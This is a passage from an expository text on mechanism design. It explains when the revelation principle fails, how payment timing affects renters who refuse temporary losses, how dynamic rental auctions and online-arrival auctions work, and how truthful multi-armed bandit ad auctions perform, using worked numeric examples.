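In his model, a designer reduces the payoffs from all the equilibria of a mechanism to one number between the worst and the best. Small changes in the payoffs can change this number only slightly. A cautious designer might use the worst payoff, and another might average the worst and the best. Both would do worse in some environments if they used only truthful direct mechanisms, even when types are independent and each agent's payoff depends only on its own type and the outcome.

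In his simplest example, Ana and Ben each have type 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each reports a type. Each gets 0 if both are honest or both lie, and −1 if only one of them lies, so each wants to do whatever the other does. Suppose the designer gets 8 if both are honest, 4 if both lie and 2 if only one lies. Both being honest is an equilibrium, and so is both lying. There are also mixed equilibria where each is honest half the time and the designer expects 8/4 + 4/4 + 2/2 = 4. A cautious designer therefore values this mechanism at 4.

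Whitmeyer then lets each agent send a third message, *C*. The following payoffs for the agents are one way to make his argument work.

| Agent's message | Other is honest | Other lies | Other sends *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest report | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| *C* | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Sending *C* is better than lying in every column, so nobody lies. Honesty is then better than *C* in both remaining columns. The only equilibrium is for both players to be honest, which gives the designer 8 for certain even though nobody sends *C*.

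A direct mechanism has no spare report to use for this message. The designer gets 8 only when the outcome matches both agents' types exactly, so an agent with two types needs both of its reports to distinguish them. Any direct mechanism with an equilibrium worth 8 is therefore the original one, perhaps with the labels swapped, and so also has the equilibria worth 4. Whitmeyer shows that a designer who does not assume that the agents will play the best equilibrium can't get arbitrarily close to 8 with a direct mechanism.

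If types are independent, each agent cares only about its own type, the outcome and its payment, and the designer can set any payments, then the designer can get as close as they like to their payoff from any equilibrium of any mechanism by using a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest reporting. The designer builds this mechanism by adding side payments to one in which honesty is already strictly best for each agent when the others are honest.

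Suppose Ana and Ben each have a high or a low value with equal probability. The designer makes Ana pay Ben a fixed sum if their reports match, and makes Ben pay Ana the same sum if they differ. If Ben is honest, the reports match half the time whatever Ana says, so the side payments don't affect her choice. If Ben reports "high" too often, Ana gains by reporting "low", and Ben then wants to report "low" too. If these payments were all that mattered, the only equilibrium would be for each of them to report "high" half the time. Ana's payoff depends on how often Ben makes each report, not on whether his reports are true, so honesty is her best choice once he reports "high" half the time.

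The side payments may have to be large to outweigh whatever the agents could gain in other equilibria. An agent who refuses to be at a net loss on any day might not accept them.

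## Agents who refuse a temporary loss, and the timing of payments

A renter who refuses to be behind on any day cares about when payments are due as well as their total. Suppose a van costs 3, 4 and 2 on three successive days. Under overall individual rationality, any renter who values the van at 3 or more a day accepts, because the total is 9. Under stagewise individual rationality, the renter must value it at 3.5 or more a day, because the first two days cost 7.

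| Day | Payment | Paid so far | Average per day so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 |

The highest number in the last column is the schedule's *filter*. For payments *p*₁, …, *p*ₓ, it is the largest value of (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₗ)/*l* over days *l* from 1 to *x*. A stagewise renter accepts the schedule only if *v* is at least the filter. A renter with a value of 3.2 refuses because they would be 0.6 behind after the second day, even though they would end 0.6 ahead.

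Payment schedules with the same total of 9 can have different filters. Paying 2, 3 and 4 gives a filter of 3, paying 4, 3 and 2 gives a filter of 4, and paying everything on the first day gives a filter of 9. No schedule has a filter below its overall average, and equal payments always give a filter equal to that average. A filter can only keep out renters with low values, because anyone with a higher value is further ahead on every day.

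Renters may refuse a temporary loss because they have no money to spare, or because they doubt that the owner will still hand over the van on Wednesday. *Prior-free Dynamic Mechanism Design With Limited Liability* (Braverman, Schneider and Weinberg, 2021) addresses the second reason. It studies a seller with a stream of items and bidders whose value for an item changes from round to round. The seller could "sell the business" by auctioning the whole stream at the start, but the winner would have to pay a large sum and trust the seller in every later round. The paper therefore requires that bidders never pay more than an item is worth to them in that round. This limit is stricter than the one in the rental model, since a gain on Monday can't cover a loss on Tuesday, and it would raise the lowest acceptable value for payments of 3, 4 and 2 from 3.5 to 4. Under this limit, with two bidders whose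 values can follow any pattern, no mechanism can guarantee the seller more than 2/*e*, or about 74%, of what selling the business would bring in.

### Copying the payments day by day

In the three-day example, values are spread evenly between 0 and 8, and renters with a value of 6 or more take plan two and pay 6, 2 and 2. The single-bid auction copies those payments exactly. An owner who kept the total of 10 but changed the payment dates would get a different result.

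| Plan two's payments | Filter | Who takes plan two | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 2 | 6 | values of 6 and above | 4.25 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 10 | nobody | 3.75 |
| 3.33 each day | 3.33 | values of 3.5 and above | 5.81 |

If the owner requires all 10 on Monday, renters who would have taken plan two take two days for 8 instead. If the owner spreads the 10 evenly, renters with values between 3.5 and 6 switch to plan two, which they had preferred all along. The renters' average surplus also rises, from 3.375 to 4.09.

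The even schedule is better for everybody here, but the reduction to a single bid does not justify it. The argument for honest bidding relies on each renter choosing from schedules that were already available, and three payments of 3.33 was not one of them. Changing the timing of payments is a separate step that needs its own proof and sometimes makes the designer worse off.

Renters respond to a schedule's length, total and filter, so the owner can change the timing of payments without affecting renters' choices if these three stay the same. Berzack and colleagues observe that the first payment can always equal the filter, with the rest spread evenly over the remaining days. Payments of 3, 4 and 2 would become 3.5, 2.75 and 2.75. Renters also have no reason to quit such a schedule early, because no later payment exceeds the filter, which is at most their value for a day.

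The direct mechanism that Braverman and colleagues use also sets a payment for each round. Bidders report their values for every round at the start, and the seller replies with each round's allocation and price, plus a refund at the end. A bidder who pays anything other than the stated price gets nothing from then on.

If renters cared only about the final total, the designer would earn 5.81 in all three rows of the table. Berzack and colleagues prove in general (Lemma B.4) that the designer can charge such renters the same amount every day without earning less. For each bid, the designer keeps the number of days and the total payment the same and divides the total equally across the days. Each renter's gain from each bid stays the same, so everyone bids as before, and the designer's reward depends only on the total. Stagewise renters behave the same way when payments are equal, because a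 renter who is behind on any day is then also behind at the end.

### Why Myerson's lemma fails

*Myerson's lemma*, from the 1981 paper on auctions, describes every truthful mechanism for agents who care only about totals. An agent with a higher value never gets less than an agent with a lower one, and the allocation determines the payments if an agent with the lowest value gains nothing. The price of each extra day is the lowest bid that would have earned it. For example, if the lowest bids that earn one, two and three days are 3, 5 and 6, the total payments must be 3, 8 and 14.

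To prove the first part, take two renters with values *w* < *v*, who get *X*(*w*) and *X*(*v*) days for totals of *P*(*w*) and *P*(*v*). Neither gains by copying the other's bid, so

(*X*(*w*) − *X*(*v*))·*w* ≥ *P*(*w*) − *P*(*v*) ≥ (*X*(*w*) − *X*(*v*))·*v*.

Since *w* is smaller than *v*, this is possible only if *X*(*w*) is no larger than *X*(*v*). Lemma B.3 of the 2025 paper applies this argument to rentals under overall individual rationality.

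The left inequality assumes that the renter with value *w* could have made the other renter's bid. If a filter rules out that bid, the renter may want to make it but be unable to. The right inequality always holds, because a renter with a higher value can accept whatever a renter with a lower value can.

Berzack and colleagues give an example in which a truthful auction gives fewer days to renters with higher values. Values are again spread evenly between 0 and 8, and the owner makes two offers:

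- six days at 2 a day, for bids below 4;
- five days for 4 on the first day and nothing afterwards, for bids of 4 and above.

Everyone with a value below 8 would rather have the second offer, since 5*v* − 4 is then more than 6*v* − 12. A renter with a value of 3 would gain 11 from the second offer and only 6 from the first, but the second would leave them 1 behind on the first day, so they take the first offer and get six days for 12. A renter with a value of 7 gets five days for 4. Renters with values below 2 refuse both offers, so the auction must also let anyone who bids below 2 leave with nothing. Every renter then bids honestly, and the owner's average revenue is 5.

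The auction also breaks the payment rule. For this allocation, the lemma would set the total price of the five days at 8, because renters with values of 4 or more get one day fewer, which would take 4 off the price of 12. But at a price of 8, everyone with a value above 4 would rather have the six-day offer. The owner can't charge more than 4 for the five days without losing the renters with the highest values. Payments can also differ from the lemma's when the allocation rises with value. Suppose the owner wants to give three days to renters with values of at least 4, and none to anyone else. The price has to be 12 if renters look only at totals. If they are stagewise, those with values below 4 would refuse a first payment of 4, so the total can be anything from 4 to 12.

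### When equal daily payments lose nothing

In that last example, an owner who wants revenue would charge a total of 12, and could collect it as 4 a day. This is roughly why equal payments are good enough for most designers. A filter stops renters from overstating their values, but a higher total does the same and raises more revenue.

A designer who cares only about welfare is the easiest case. For each value *v*, this designer chooses the number of days *x* that maximizes *xv* − *c*(*x*), and this number never needs to fall as *v* rises. Myerson's lemma then gives the total payments. If lending the van for *x* days costs *x*², the designer gives one day to renters with values from 1, two days from 3, and three days from 5. These renters pay totals of 1, 4 and 9, or 1, 2 and 3 a day. The price per day is the average of the cut-off values up to the renter's own value, so it never exceeds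 that value, and no renter has a reason to refuse.

Berzack and colleagues show that every revenue-optimal stagewise auction has an equal-payment counterpart that earns as much. Their two-step proof starts from an auction that is both truthful and optimal.

The first step is to prove that renters with higher values never bring in less net revenue than renters with lower values, except possibly on a set of values with zero probability. Suppose instead that a group of renters brings in less than somebody with a lower value. Let Lena be the most profitable renter with a value below the group's, and let *B* be what the owner earns from her. The owner now offers Lena's number of days for the same total, split into equal payments. The owner also withdraws every deal for higher values that earns less than *B* and every deal for lower values that lasts longer than Lena's.

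Renters in the group have lost their deals. They can afford Lena's, and they won't choose a shorter one from below, because Lena preferred hers to those and a renter with a higher value cares even more about extra days. Each of them now earns the owner at least *B*. Renters below Lena who had longer rentals also lose their deals. They had wanted Lena's deal all along, since otherwise Myerson's inequalities would have ruled out their longer rentals, and only its filter had stopped them. With equal payments they can take it, which again earns the owner *B*. So the owner earns more from the group and no less from anyone else, which is impossible if the original auction was optimal. (The full proof also deals with the case where profits below the group approach a maximum that no single renter reaches.)

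The second step replaces every schedule with equal payments that have the same total. This removes the filters, so some renters switch to deals meant for higher values, which bring in at least as much by the first step. Nobody has a new reason to choose a deal meant for a lower value, since those deals were already affordable and their totals haven't changed.

The six-day example shows why the order of the steps matters. If the owner only spreads the payment of 4 over the five days, at 0.8 a day, everyone with a value of at least 0.8 accepts, and average revenue falls from 5 to 3.6. If the owner instead follows the first step and withdraws the five-day offer, everyone with a value of at least 2 pays 12, and average revenue rises to 9. In the three-day example, revenue already rose with value, from 3 to 8 to 10, so spreading the payments could only help. Neither original auction was optimal.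 With no costs, the owner's best option in the three-day example is to charge 4 a day for all three days, which earns 6.

The 2025 result for designers who value both welfare and revenue is narrower because it covers only auctions with a finite number of payment schedules. The best of these auctions can use equal payments. The proof shows that the allocation rises with value and that the total payment for each deal cannot exceed Myerson's payment, since renters would otherwise choose a shorter deal. A designer who gains from every extra unit of money therefore charges exactly that amount. Berzack and colleagues remove the restriction to a finite number of schedules in their 2026 paper.

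### When equal payments cost half the reward

A designer who wants to maximize renters' surplus would rather charge 4 than 12 for the three days. This designer wants to give long rentals to the people who value them most while collecting as little money as possible, and a filter makes that possible. Berzack and colleagues prove that the best auction charges renters only on the first day, at a price equal to the lowest value that qualifies for a deal. They call these *threshold payments*. The result covers all auctions if the goal is renters' surplus. For other goals that count payments against the designer, it covers only finite lists of schedules.

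In the example, four days remain, a new renter arrives each day, and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The owner maximizes renters' surplus. With three days or fewer left, the owner does best by lending the van to each renter for one day for free, which gives an average surplus of 0.5 a day. If the current renter keeps the van for *x* of the four days, later renters therefore lose an average surplus of (*x* − 1)/2.

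The best auction for the first renter gives one free day if the bid is below 0.5. If the bid is higher, it gives all four days and charges 0.5 on the first day.

| Renter's value | Share of renters | Average value of the days | Payment | Cost | Average net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and above | 1/2 | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The overall average is 0.625. Everyone with a value above 1/6 would prefer the four-day deal, but the filter of 0.5 keeps out those below 0.5. If the owner spread the payment evenly, at 0.125 a day, everyone above 1/6 would take the deal, and the net reward would fall to 0.29. To keep out those below 0.5 with equal payments, the owner would have to charge 1.5 in total, and the net reward would fall to 0.125.

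No auction with equal payments does better than 0.5, which the owner can get by giving everyone one free day. With equal payments Myerson's lemma holds, so a renter's gain grows with their value *z* at a rate equal to *X*(*z*), the number of days they get. The average gain over all renters is the integral of (1 − *z*)·*X*(*z*) over values *z* from 0 to 1. Since *X* rises with *z* and 1 − *z* falls, the integral is at most half the average number of days. A rental of *x* days therefore contributes at most *x*/2 and costs (*x* − 1)/2, which leaves at most 0.5.

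The argument for revenue fails here because the owner's reward does not rise steadily with value. A renter just below 0.5 brings a net reward of almost 0.5, while a renter at exactly 0.5 brings 2 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. Raising the threshold slightly would gain 0.5 from each renter at the margin, but it would also raise the payment of everyone above it, who make up half of all renters. These two effects cancel out at 0.5, so the owner still doesn't want to raise the threshold.

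The advantage grows with the number of days. Let *R*ₙ be the owner's best total reward over *n* days. A renter below the bar takes one free day and leaves the owner with *n* − 1 days, while a renter above it keeps the van until the end. The best bar for the first renter is (*R*ₙ₋₁ − 1)/(*n* − 3), which gives

*R*ₙ = *n*/2 + (*R*ₙ₋₁ − 1)² / (2(*n* − 3))

for *n* ≥ 4, starting from *R*₃ = 1.5.

| Days | Total reward, equal payments | Total reward, threshold payments | Ratio | Bar for the first renter |
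|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.13 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.71 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 15 | 24.23 | 1.62 | 0.83 |

Berzack and colleagues prove that the ratio tends to 2. The single payment never exceeds 1, however long the rental, so it hardly matters over many days. The owner can wait for someone with a value close to 1 and then lend them the van for the rest of the period, for a surplus of nearly 1 a day.

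If renters cared only about totals, the owner could not beat 0.5 a day. So the renters' refusal to run a temporary loss makes them better off as a group here. Not every renter benefits, since those who arrive while the van is out get nothing.

### Other limits, and more than one buyer

In their 2026 paper, Berzack and colleagues examine which of these results depend on running losses in particular. They consider any limit on buyers that meets two conditions. First, a buyer with a higher value must be able to do everything that a buyer with a lower value can. Second, the limit must never stop an honest buyer from accepting a deal that happens all at once and is certain to leave them no worse off. Refusing running losses meets both conditions, as do refusing any risk of a loss and never bidding above one's value. A fixed budget fails the second because it can stop a buyer from paying a price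 that the goods are worth to them.

The auction that maximizes revenue, welfare or a mixture of the two for ordinary buyers is also the best for buyers with any of these limits. This holds for any number of buyers with independent values. The proof can't apply Myerson's lemma in full to every truthful auction. But the first condition ensures that buyers can always imitate someone with a lower value, so the lemma's payments are still the most that a truthful auction can charge.

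The rest of the proof reassigns the days among renters. In the six-day example, a quarter of renters get nothing, a quarter get six days, and half get five. The owner can keep these shares but give the six days to the quarter with the highest values. Renters with values from 2 to 6 then pay 10 for five days, and those with values of 6 or more pay 16 for six days. Average revenue rises from 5 to 9, and the average total value that renters place on their days rises from 19.5 to 20.5.

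With several buyers, a change to one buyer's allocation can leave too few units for the others. Berzack and colleagues avoid this by having the seller replace each of one buyer's bids with a substitute, chosen so that the substitutes have the same distribution as the buyer's real values. The other buyers face the same odds as before, so they have no reason to change their bids. The seller repeats this for each buyer in turn.

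A seller who wants to maximize buyers' surplus can give everything to the highest bidder for free if buyers never bid above their value, because no buyer can then win by exaggerating. If buyers instead refuse running losses, the seller can use threshold payments again, but ties become a problem.

Suppose there are three units and two buyers, each with a value per unit spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller would like to give all three units to the higher bidder, who pays the other's bid for the first unit and nothing for the rest. If both buyers bid honestly, the average surplus would be 5/3, compared with 3/2 from giving the units away at random, which is the best the seller can do with buyers who care only about their total gain. But if both buyers have the same value, *w*, either could bid slightly more, pay *w* for the first unit without ever being behind, and finish 2*w* ahead. To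 keep both honest, the seller would have to leave each with a gain of at least 2*w*, which is impossible because the three units are worth only 3*w* in total.

No deterministic auction in which honesty is a dominant strategy reaches an average surplus of 5/3, even though ties have zero probability. The seller can get as close as they like by requiring the winner to outbid the other buyer by a small margin and adding that margin to the price. With a margin of 0.01, the average surplus is about 1.637.

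## Several agents, together or one after another

When several agents take part, each one's best plan may depend on what the others do, and a long procedure lets them watch one another. The designer can still replace the procedure with one sealed report from each agent, then carry out each agent's plan on its behalf.

### Several agents at once

Ana, Ben and Cleo value a painting at 7, 5 and 2. In an ascending auction, the price rises steadily from 0, and bidders keep a hand up while they are willing to pay the current price. As soon as only one hand is up, the auction ends and that bidder buys at the current price. Until then, a bidder may lower a hand and raise it again. If everyone keeps a hand up until the price reaches their own value, Cleo lowers hers at 2 and Ben lowers his at 5, and Ana buys the painting for 5.

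A plan in this auction covers what to do at every price, given whose hands have been up so far. For the sealed version, the seller asks all three for their values, works out the plan that each would have followed, and plays the plans against one another on paper. If *σ*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ) is the plan of agent *i* with value *v*ᵢ in the multi-stage mechanism *A*, the new mechanism is

*A*′(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ) = *A*(*σ*₁(*b*₁), …, *σ*ₙ(*b*ₙ)).

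Here this gives the second-price auction. With reports of 7, 5 and 2, Ana again pays 5.

The argument for honesty is the same as with a single message, because any report leads to a plan that Ana could have followed herself. So if the original plans were an equilibrium, honest reporting is too, and the seller's reward does not change.

The sealed version can be truthful in a stronger sense than the original. In the ascending auction, staying in up to 7 is Ana's best plan if Ben and Cleo also stay in up to their values, whatever those are. To win, she must pay the higher of their two values, which she wants to do only if it is below 7. These plans therefore form an ex post equilibrium. But staying in up to one's value is not a dominant strategy, because rivals can react to what they see, which they can't do in the sealed version.

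Suppose Ben looks at Ana when the price is 1. If her hand is up, he stays in until 20, and if not, he drops out at 3. If Ana has her hand up from the start, she drops out at 7 and gains nothing. If she first raises it at 1.5, Cleo drops out at 2 and Ben at 3, and Ana gains 4. Ben's plan is foolish, since it can leave him paying 7 for a painting he values at 5, but a dominant strategy has to be best even against foolish plans.

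In the sealed version, Ben can only submit a number, which the seller turns into the plan of an honest bidder with that value. Ana never faces a plan that depends on her hand. Any number Ben submits is one that an honest Ben might have submitted, and the ex post equilibrium already covers all of those. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy. (If lowering a hand were final, staying in up to one's value would be dominant in the ascending auction too, because Ana could no longer influence Ben without giving up the painting.)

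The last step holds only if values are private, meaning that nobody else's information affects what the painting is worth to Ana. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben are the only bidders, that each has an estimate of the painting's quality, and that the painting is worth a bidder's own estimate plus half of the other's. In one equilibrium of the ascending auction, each stays in until the price is 1.5 times their own estimate. In the sealed version, the higher report wins and the winner pays 1.5 times the lower one. If Ana's estimate is 4 and Ben honestly reports 2, she pays 3 for a painting worth 5 to her. But if Ben's estimate is 0 and he reports 3, an honest Ana pays 4.5 for a painting worth 4 to her. Honest reporting is still an ex post equilibrium, but it is not a dominant strategy.

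The reports also have to stay secret if honesty is best only on average, as in the auction that charged the winner half of their report. In *Online Mechanisms*, Parkes (2007) calls a mechanism "closed" if agents get no feedback before they report.

### A new renter every day

Berzack and colleagues (2025, Theorem 3.1) show that in the rental model, the owner can plan every day's auction in advance. Before the first customer arrives, the owner writes one auction for each day, then uses it if the van is there that morning. Thursday's rules don't need to depend on what has happened since Monday. By the lemma for a single renter, each day's auction can be a truthful one with a single opening bid.

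The auctions influence one another only through a cost. Let *R*(*m*) be the most that the owner can expect to earn from the last *m* days. If *n* days remain, including today, renting out the van for *x* days costs

*c*(*x*) = *R*(*n* − 1) − *R*(*n* − *x*) for *x* ≥ 1, and *c*(0) = 0.

This is the *opportunity cost*, the expected reward that the owner gives up because the van is away. A one-day rental has no opportunity cost, since the van is back by the time the next customer arrives.

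Berzack and colleagues' proof starts with an optimal mechanism whose rules may depend on the past. Working from the last day to the first, it replaces each day's rules with a fixed auction that is best given the fixed auctions that follow. These replacements don't affect earlier days, because earlier renters don't care what the owner offers to later ones. They also don't lower the expected reward, because the customers' values are independent, so the past contains no information about the customers still to come.

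The second step is to find each day's best auction. If today's renter takes the van for *x* days, the owner earns today's reward and can then expect *R*(*n* − *x*), for a total of *R*(*n* − 1) plus today's reward minus *c*(*x*). Today's auction doesn't affect *R*(*n* − 1), so the best auction is the one that maximizes today's reward minus *c*(*x*).

Suppose the owner wants revenue, two days remain, and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the last day, a price of *p* earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, so the best price is 1/2, and *R*(1) is 1/4. On the first day, a one-day rental gives up no later revenue, while a two-day rental gives up the 1/4 expected from the last day. Myerson's 1981 paper implies that the owner earns on average 2*v* − 1, which Myerson calls the *virtual value*, for each day that a renter with value *v* gets. The owner should therefore give the renter the first day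 if 2*v* − 1 is at least 0 and the second if it is at least 1/4, so the cut-offs are 1/2 and 5/8.

The owner therefore charges 1/2 for one day and 1/2 + 5/8 = 9/8 for two. A renter with a value of 5/8 gains 1/8 either way, and renters with higher values take both days. Average revenue from the first day's renter is 1/8 × 1/2 + 3/8 × 9/8 = 31/64. The van is available on the second day with probability 5/8 and then earns 1/4 on average, which adds 10/64. The total is 41/64, compared with 1/2 from renting day by day. An owner who ignored the opportunity cost would charge 1 for two days and earn 40/64.

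Renters who refuse a temporary loss also accept these prices. Split evenly over two days, the price of 9/8 comes to 9/16 a day, which is less than the daily value of anyone who takes the longer rental.

The same calculation gives the prices when three days remain.

| Days left | Price of one day | Price of all remaining days | Lowest value that takes all of them | Expected total | Total from one-day rentals |
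|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.75 |

With three days left, the owner never offers a two-day rental. Extending a rental from one day to two costs the owner 25/64, but extending it from two to three costs only another 16/64, so any renter worth keeping for a second day is also worth keeping for a third.

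In their 2026 paper, Berzack and colleagues extend the rental model to several customers a day, only one of whom can have the van. With two customers a day and the same values as before, the owner's best auction on the last day is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2, which earns 5/12 on average. When two days remain, the higher bidder gets one day for a bid above 1/2 and two days for a bid above 17/24. The winner pays the higher of 1/2 and the other customer's bid for the first day, and the higher of 17/24 and that bid for the second. This earns about 0.99 in total on average, compared with 0.83 from one-day rentals.

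The theorem relies on independent values. If a festival fills the town for a week, a high bid on Monday is a sign that Tuesday's customer will also pay a lot, and the owner may earn more by adjusting Tuesday's prices.

The assumption that customers cannot come back also matters. In the two-day example, a renter who could return on Tuesday would rather pay 1/2 twice than 9/8 once. Berzack and colleagues leave open what the owner should do if renters can extend a rental or reserve the van in advance.

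### Customers who choose when to arrive

When buyers can choose when to show up, their private information includes when they arrived and how long they can wait. Parkes gives the example of a seller who can make one ice cream an hour and has to sell it before it melts. Ana and Ben arrive in the first hour and can wait until the second, while Cleo is there only in the second hour. An ice cream is worth 100 to Ana, 80 to Ben and 60 to Cleo. Suppose the seller holds a second-price auction every hour.

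| Ana's bid | First hour | Second hour | Ana's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, from the first hour | Ana pays 80 | Ben pays 60 | 20 |
| 61, from the first hour | Ben pays 61 | Ana pays 60 | 40 |
| 80, from the second hour | Ben pays 0 | Ana pays 60 | 40 |

With an auction every hour, Ana can choose which one to win, and so whom to compete against.

Parkes restores honest bidding by changing the payments. The seller still sells to the highest remaining bidder each hour, but each winner pays the lowest bid that would have won at some point during their stay. Ana could have won in the second hour with a bid just above 60, so she pays 60, and so does Ben.

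This works if the rule for choosing winners is *monotonic*, which roughly means that a winning buyer would still win with a higher bid, an earlier arrival or a later departure. Parkes also assumes that buyers can't claim to have arrived earlier than they did, because before then they didn't know about the auction or what they wanted. Nor can they claim to be staying longer than they will. So buyers can only lie about time by reporting a later arrival or an earlier departure. Reporting a shorter stay gives a buyer fewer chances to win, so it can't lower the price. The buyer's own bid doesn't affect the price either, so bidding one's value is a dominant strategy.

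Selling to the highest bidder each hour always achieves at least half the total value that a seller who knew all future arrivals could achieve. If the better-informed seller would serve a buyer whom the hourly seller never serves, the hourly seller must have served someone with at least as high a value in that same hour. Each buyer served therefore makes up for at most one buyer missed. Parkes proves that no deterministic truthful auction can guarantee more than half if buyers can refuse to take a loss. An algorithm that doesn't have to be truthful can guarantee about 62%.

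If buyers can exaggerate how long they will stay, no such auction can guarantee any fixed share of the value. In the worst case, a seller may serve only one of many patient buyers who were all present in the first hour, although there was time to serve them all. The seller can prevent this by delivering only at the reported departure time. For example, someone who rents out computing power can run a job early and hold back the result until then.

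Hidden departure times can also make the revelation principle fail. In another of Parkes's examples, a seller has one item and one buyer, who values it at 1 and may leave before the second hour. The seller offers the item for 3 in the first hour, with a refund of 2.01 if the buyer asks for it in the second. A patient buyer accepts and pays 0.99 overall, while an impatient one refuses because they will leave before they can collect the refund. If the seller instead asks for a single report and charges the patient type 0.99, the impatient buyer pretends to be patient. To fix this, Parkes adds a "heartbeat", a message with no content that the agent must send in every period until its reported departure. With heartbeats, one opening bid is enough again.

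Hidden arrival also matters when there is only one item to sell. Suppose six buyers arrive over time, and the seller watches the first two bids and then sells to the next buyer who bids more than both, at the higher of those two bids. Ana, with a value of 6, arrives in period 1 and stays until period 7. Buyers with values of 2, 4 and 8 arrive in periods 3, 4 and 6. If Ana bids on arrival, the first two bids are 6 and 2, and the buyer with a value of 8 gets the item for 6. If she waits until period 5, the first two bids are 2 and 4, and she buys it for 4.

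To remove this advantage, the seller can wait for the second bid and immediately offer the item to the higher bidder, if still present, at the price of the lower bid. Ana then gets it in period 3 for 2. Parkes shows that under this rule, bidding honestly on arrival is a dominant strategy even if buyers can misstate when they will leave.

### Paying for clicks

*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies online advertising auctions in which the designer learns over time but the advertisers bid only once, before the first round. Each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it, but nobody knows at the start how often users will click on each ad. In each of *T* rounds, the designer shows one ad and sees whether the user clicks on it. The advertisers pay after the last round.

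The designer sees the clicks without the advertisers' help, so advertisers have nothing to add after their opening bids, unlike bidders who privately learn their values during play. But the payments can depend on clicks that nobody saw, which creates a new problem.

Suppose Ana is an established advertiser and Ben is new. In the first of two rounds, the designer shows the ad with the higher bid. If this is Ana's ad, the designer shows it again in the second round. If it is Ben's, the designer shows it again if it got a click and switches to Ana's if it didn't. Ana bids 2 per click, Ben bids 1, and Ana's ad gets a click in both rounds.

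For each click, Ana should pay the lowest bid at which the designer would still have shown her ad in that round. In the first round this is 1. In the second it is also 1 if Ben's ad would have got a click in the first round. If it would not have, the lowest bid is 0, because Ana would have had the second round anyway. The designer didn't show Ben's ad, so nobody can know whether she owes 2 or 1 in total.

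A designer without this problem faces a standard *multi-armed bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. It must divide its rounds between exploring the options and using the one that looks best. Researchers measure its performance by its *regret*, here the expected total value lost compared with always showing the best ad. The best ordinary algorithms keep regret to the order of √*T*.

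Babaioff and colleagues show in the 2008 paper that deterministic truthful rules do much worse. Truthful here means that an honest bid is best whatever the others bid and whichever ads the users would click. With two advertisers, and under mild conditions such as not depending on the currency unit, such a rule must separate exploring from using what it has learned. It must choose the ad without looking at the bids in any round whose clicks can affect later choices. Regret is then at least of the order of *T*^(2/3), which, ignoring constants, is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

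The simplest such rule is to show each ad equally often for a while, regardless of bids, and then choose one ad for all remaining rounds. Suppose the estimated click rates after the first phase are 10% for Ana's ad and 5% for Ben's, and Ana bid 2 per click and Ben bid 3. The designer chooses Ana's ad, because 10% of 2 is more than 5% of 3, and charges her 1.5 per click, the lowest bid that would still have won.

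A rough calculation shows where *T*^(2/3) comes from. Exploring for *m* rounds loses value in proportion to *m*. It also leaves an error of about 1/√*m* in the estimates, which can lose another *T*/√*m* over the remaining rounds. The two losses are equal when *m* is *T*^(2/3).

The difference is even larger if one ad is clearly the best, because the regret of good ordinary algorithms then grows only with the logarithm of *T*, while the regret of rules that separate exploration grows as a power of *T*. With more than two advertisers, Babaioff and colleagues prove the limits only for rules in which a change in one advertiser's bid never moves a round from one rival to another, and they leave open whether the limits hold without this condition. Their bounds still apply if advertisers can change their bids in every round, so the single opening bid does not cause the loss.

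Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, remove the loss by randomizing. The designer keeps each bid with high probability and otherwise replaces it with a random lower one, then runs the auction once on the resulting bids. Advertisers pay their full original bid for each click, and those whose bids the designer lowered get a rebate.

Suppose there is one round and Ana's ad is sure to get a click if the designer shows it. Ana bids 2, and Ben's bid of 1 stays as it is. The designer lowers Ana's bid with probability 0.1.

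- With a probability of 0.9, Ana's bid stays at 2, and she gets the click and pays 2.
- With a probability of about 0.05, the designer lowers her bid but it still beats Ben's. She gets the click, pays 2 and receives a rebate of 2/0.1 = 20.
- Otherwise she gets nothing and pays nothing.

On average, she pays about 0.96 for a 95% chance of a click, which is close to Ben's bid of 1 per click. (The designer may lower a replaced bid again by the same procedure, which makes the average payment exactly right.)

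The designer no longer needs to guess what would have happened at a lower bid, because the auction sometimes runs with one. The payments depend only on clicks that the designer saw. The procedure works for any rule under which a higher bid never brings fewer clicks. Babaioff and colleagues also construct such a rule with regret of order √*T*, which closes the gap to ordinary algorithms.

Bidding honestly is now best on average over the designer's random draws, for every possible pattern of clicks. An honest advertiser never loses money, but payments vary a lot. If the designer lowers bids less often, the outcome is closer to that of the original rule, but the rebates have to be larger.

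In the rental auction, the designer could replace a random rule with the best of its possible draws, provided that the renter saw the draw before deciding. That doesn't work here because if Ana knew the designer would leave her bid alone, she would know she had to pay it in full, and she would bid just above 1.

### Reporting a whole table of values

An opening bid can contain much more than one number. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) studies auctions that repeat indefinitely in a changing market. In each round, the market is in one of several states, such as busy or quiet, and the seller chooses an allocation. The state and the allocation affect what the bidders gain in that round and how likely each state is in the next.

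Before the first round, each bidder submits a table with its value for every combination of state and allocation. With three bidders and one item, there are four allocations, so a table covering ten states has 40 entries. With five different items instead of one, there are 1,024 allocations and the table has 10,240 entries.

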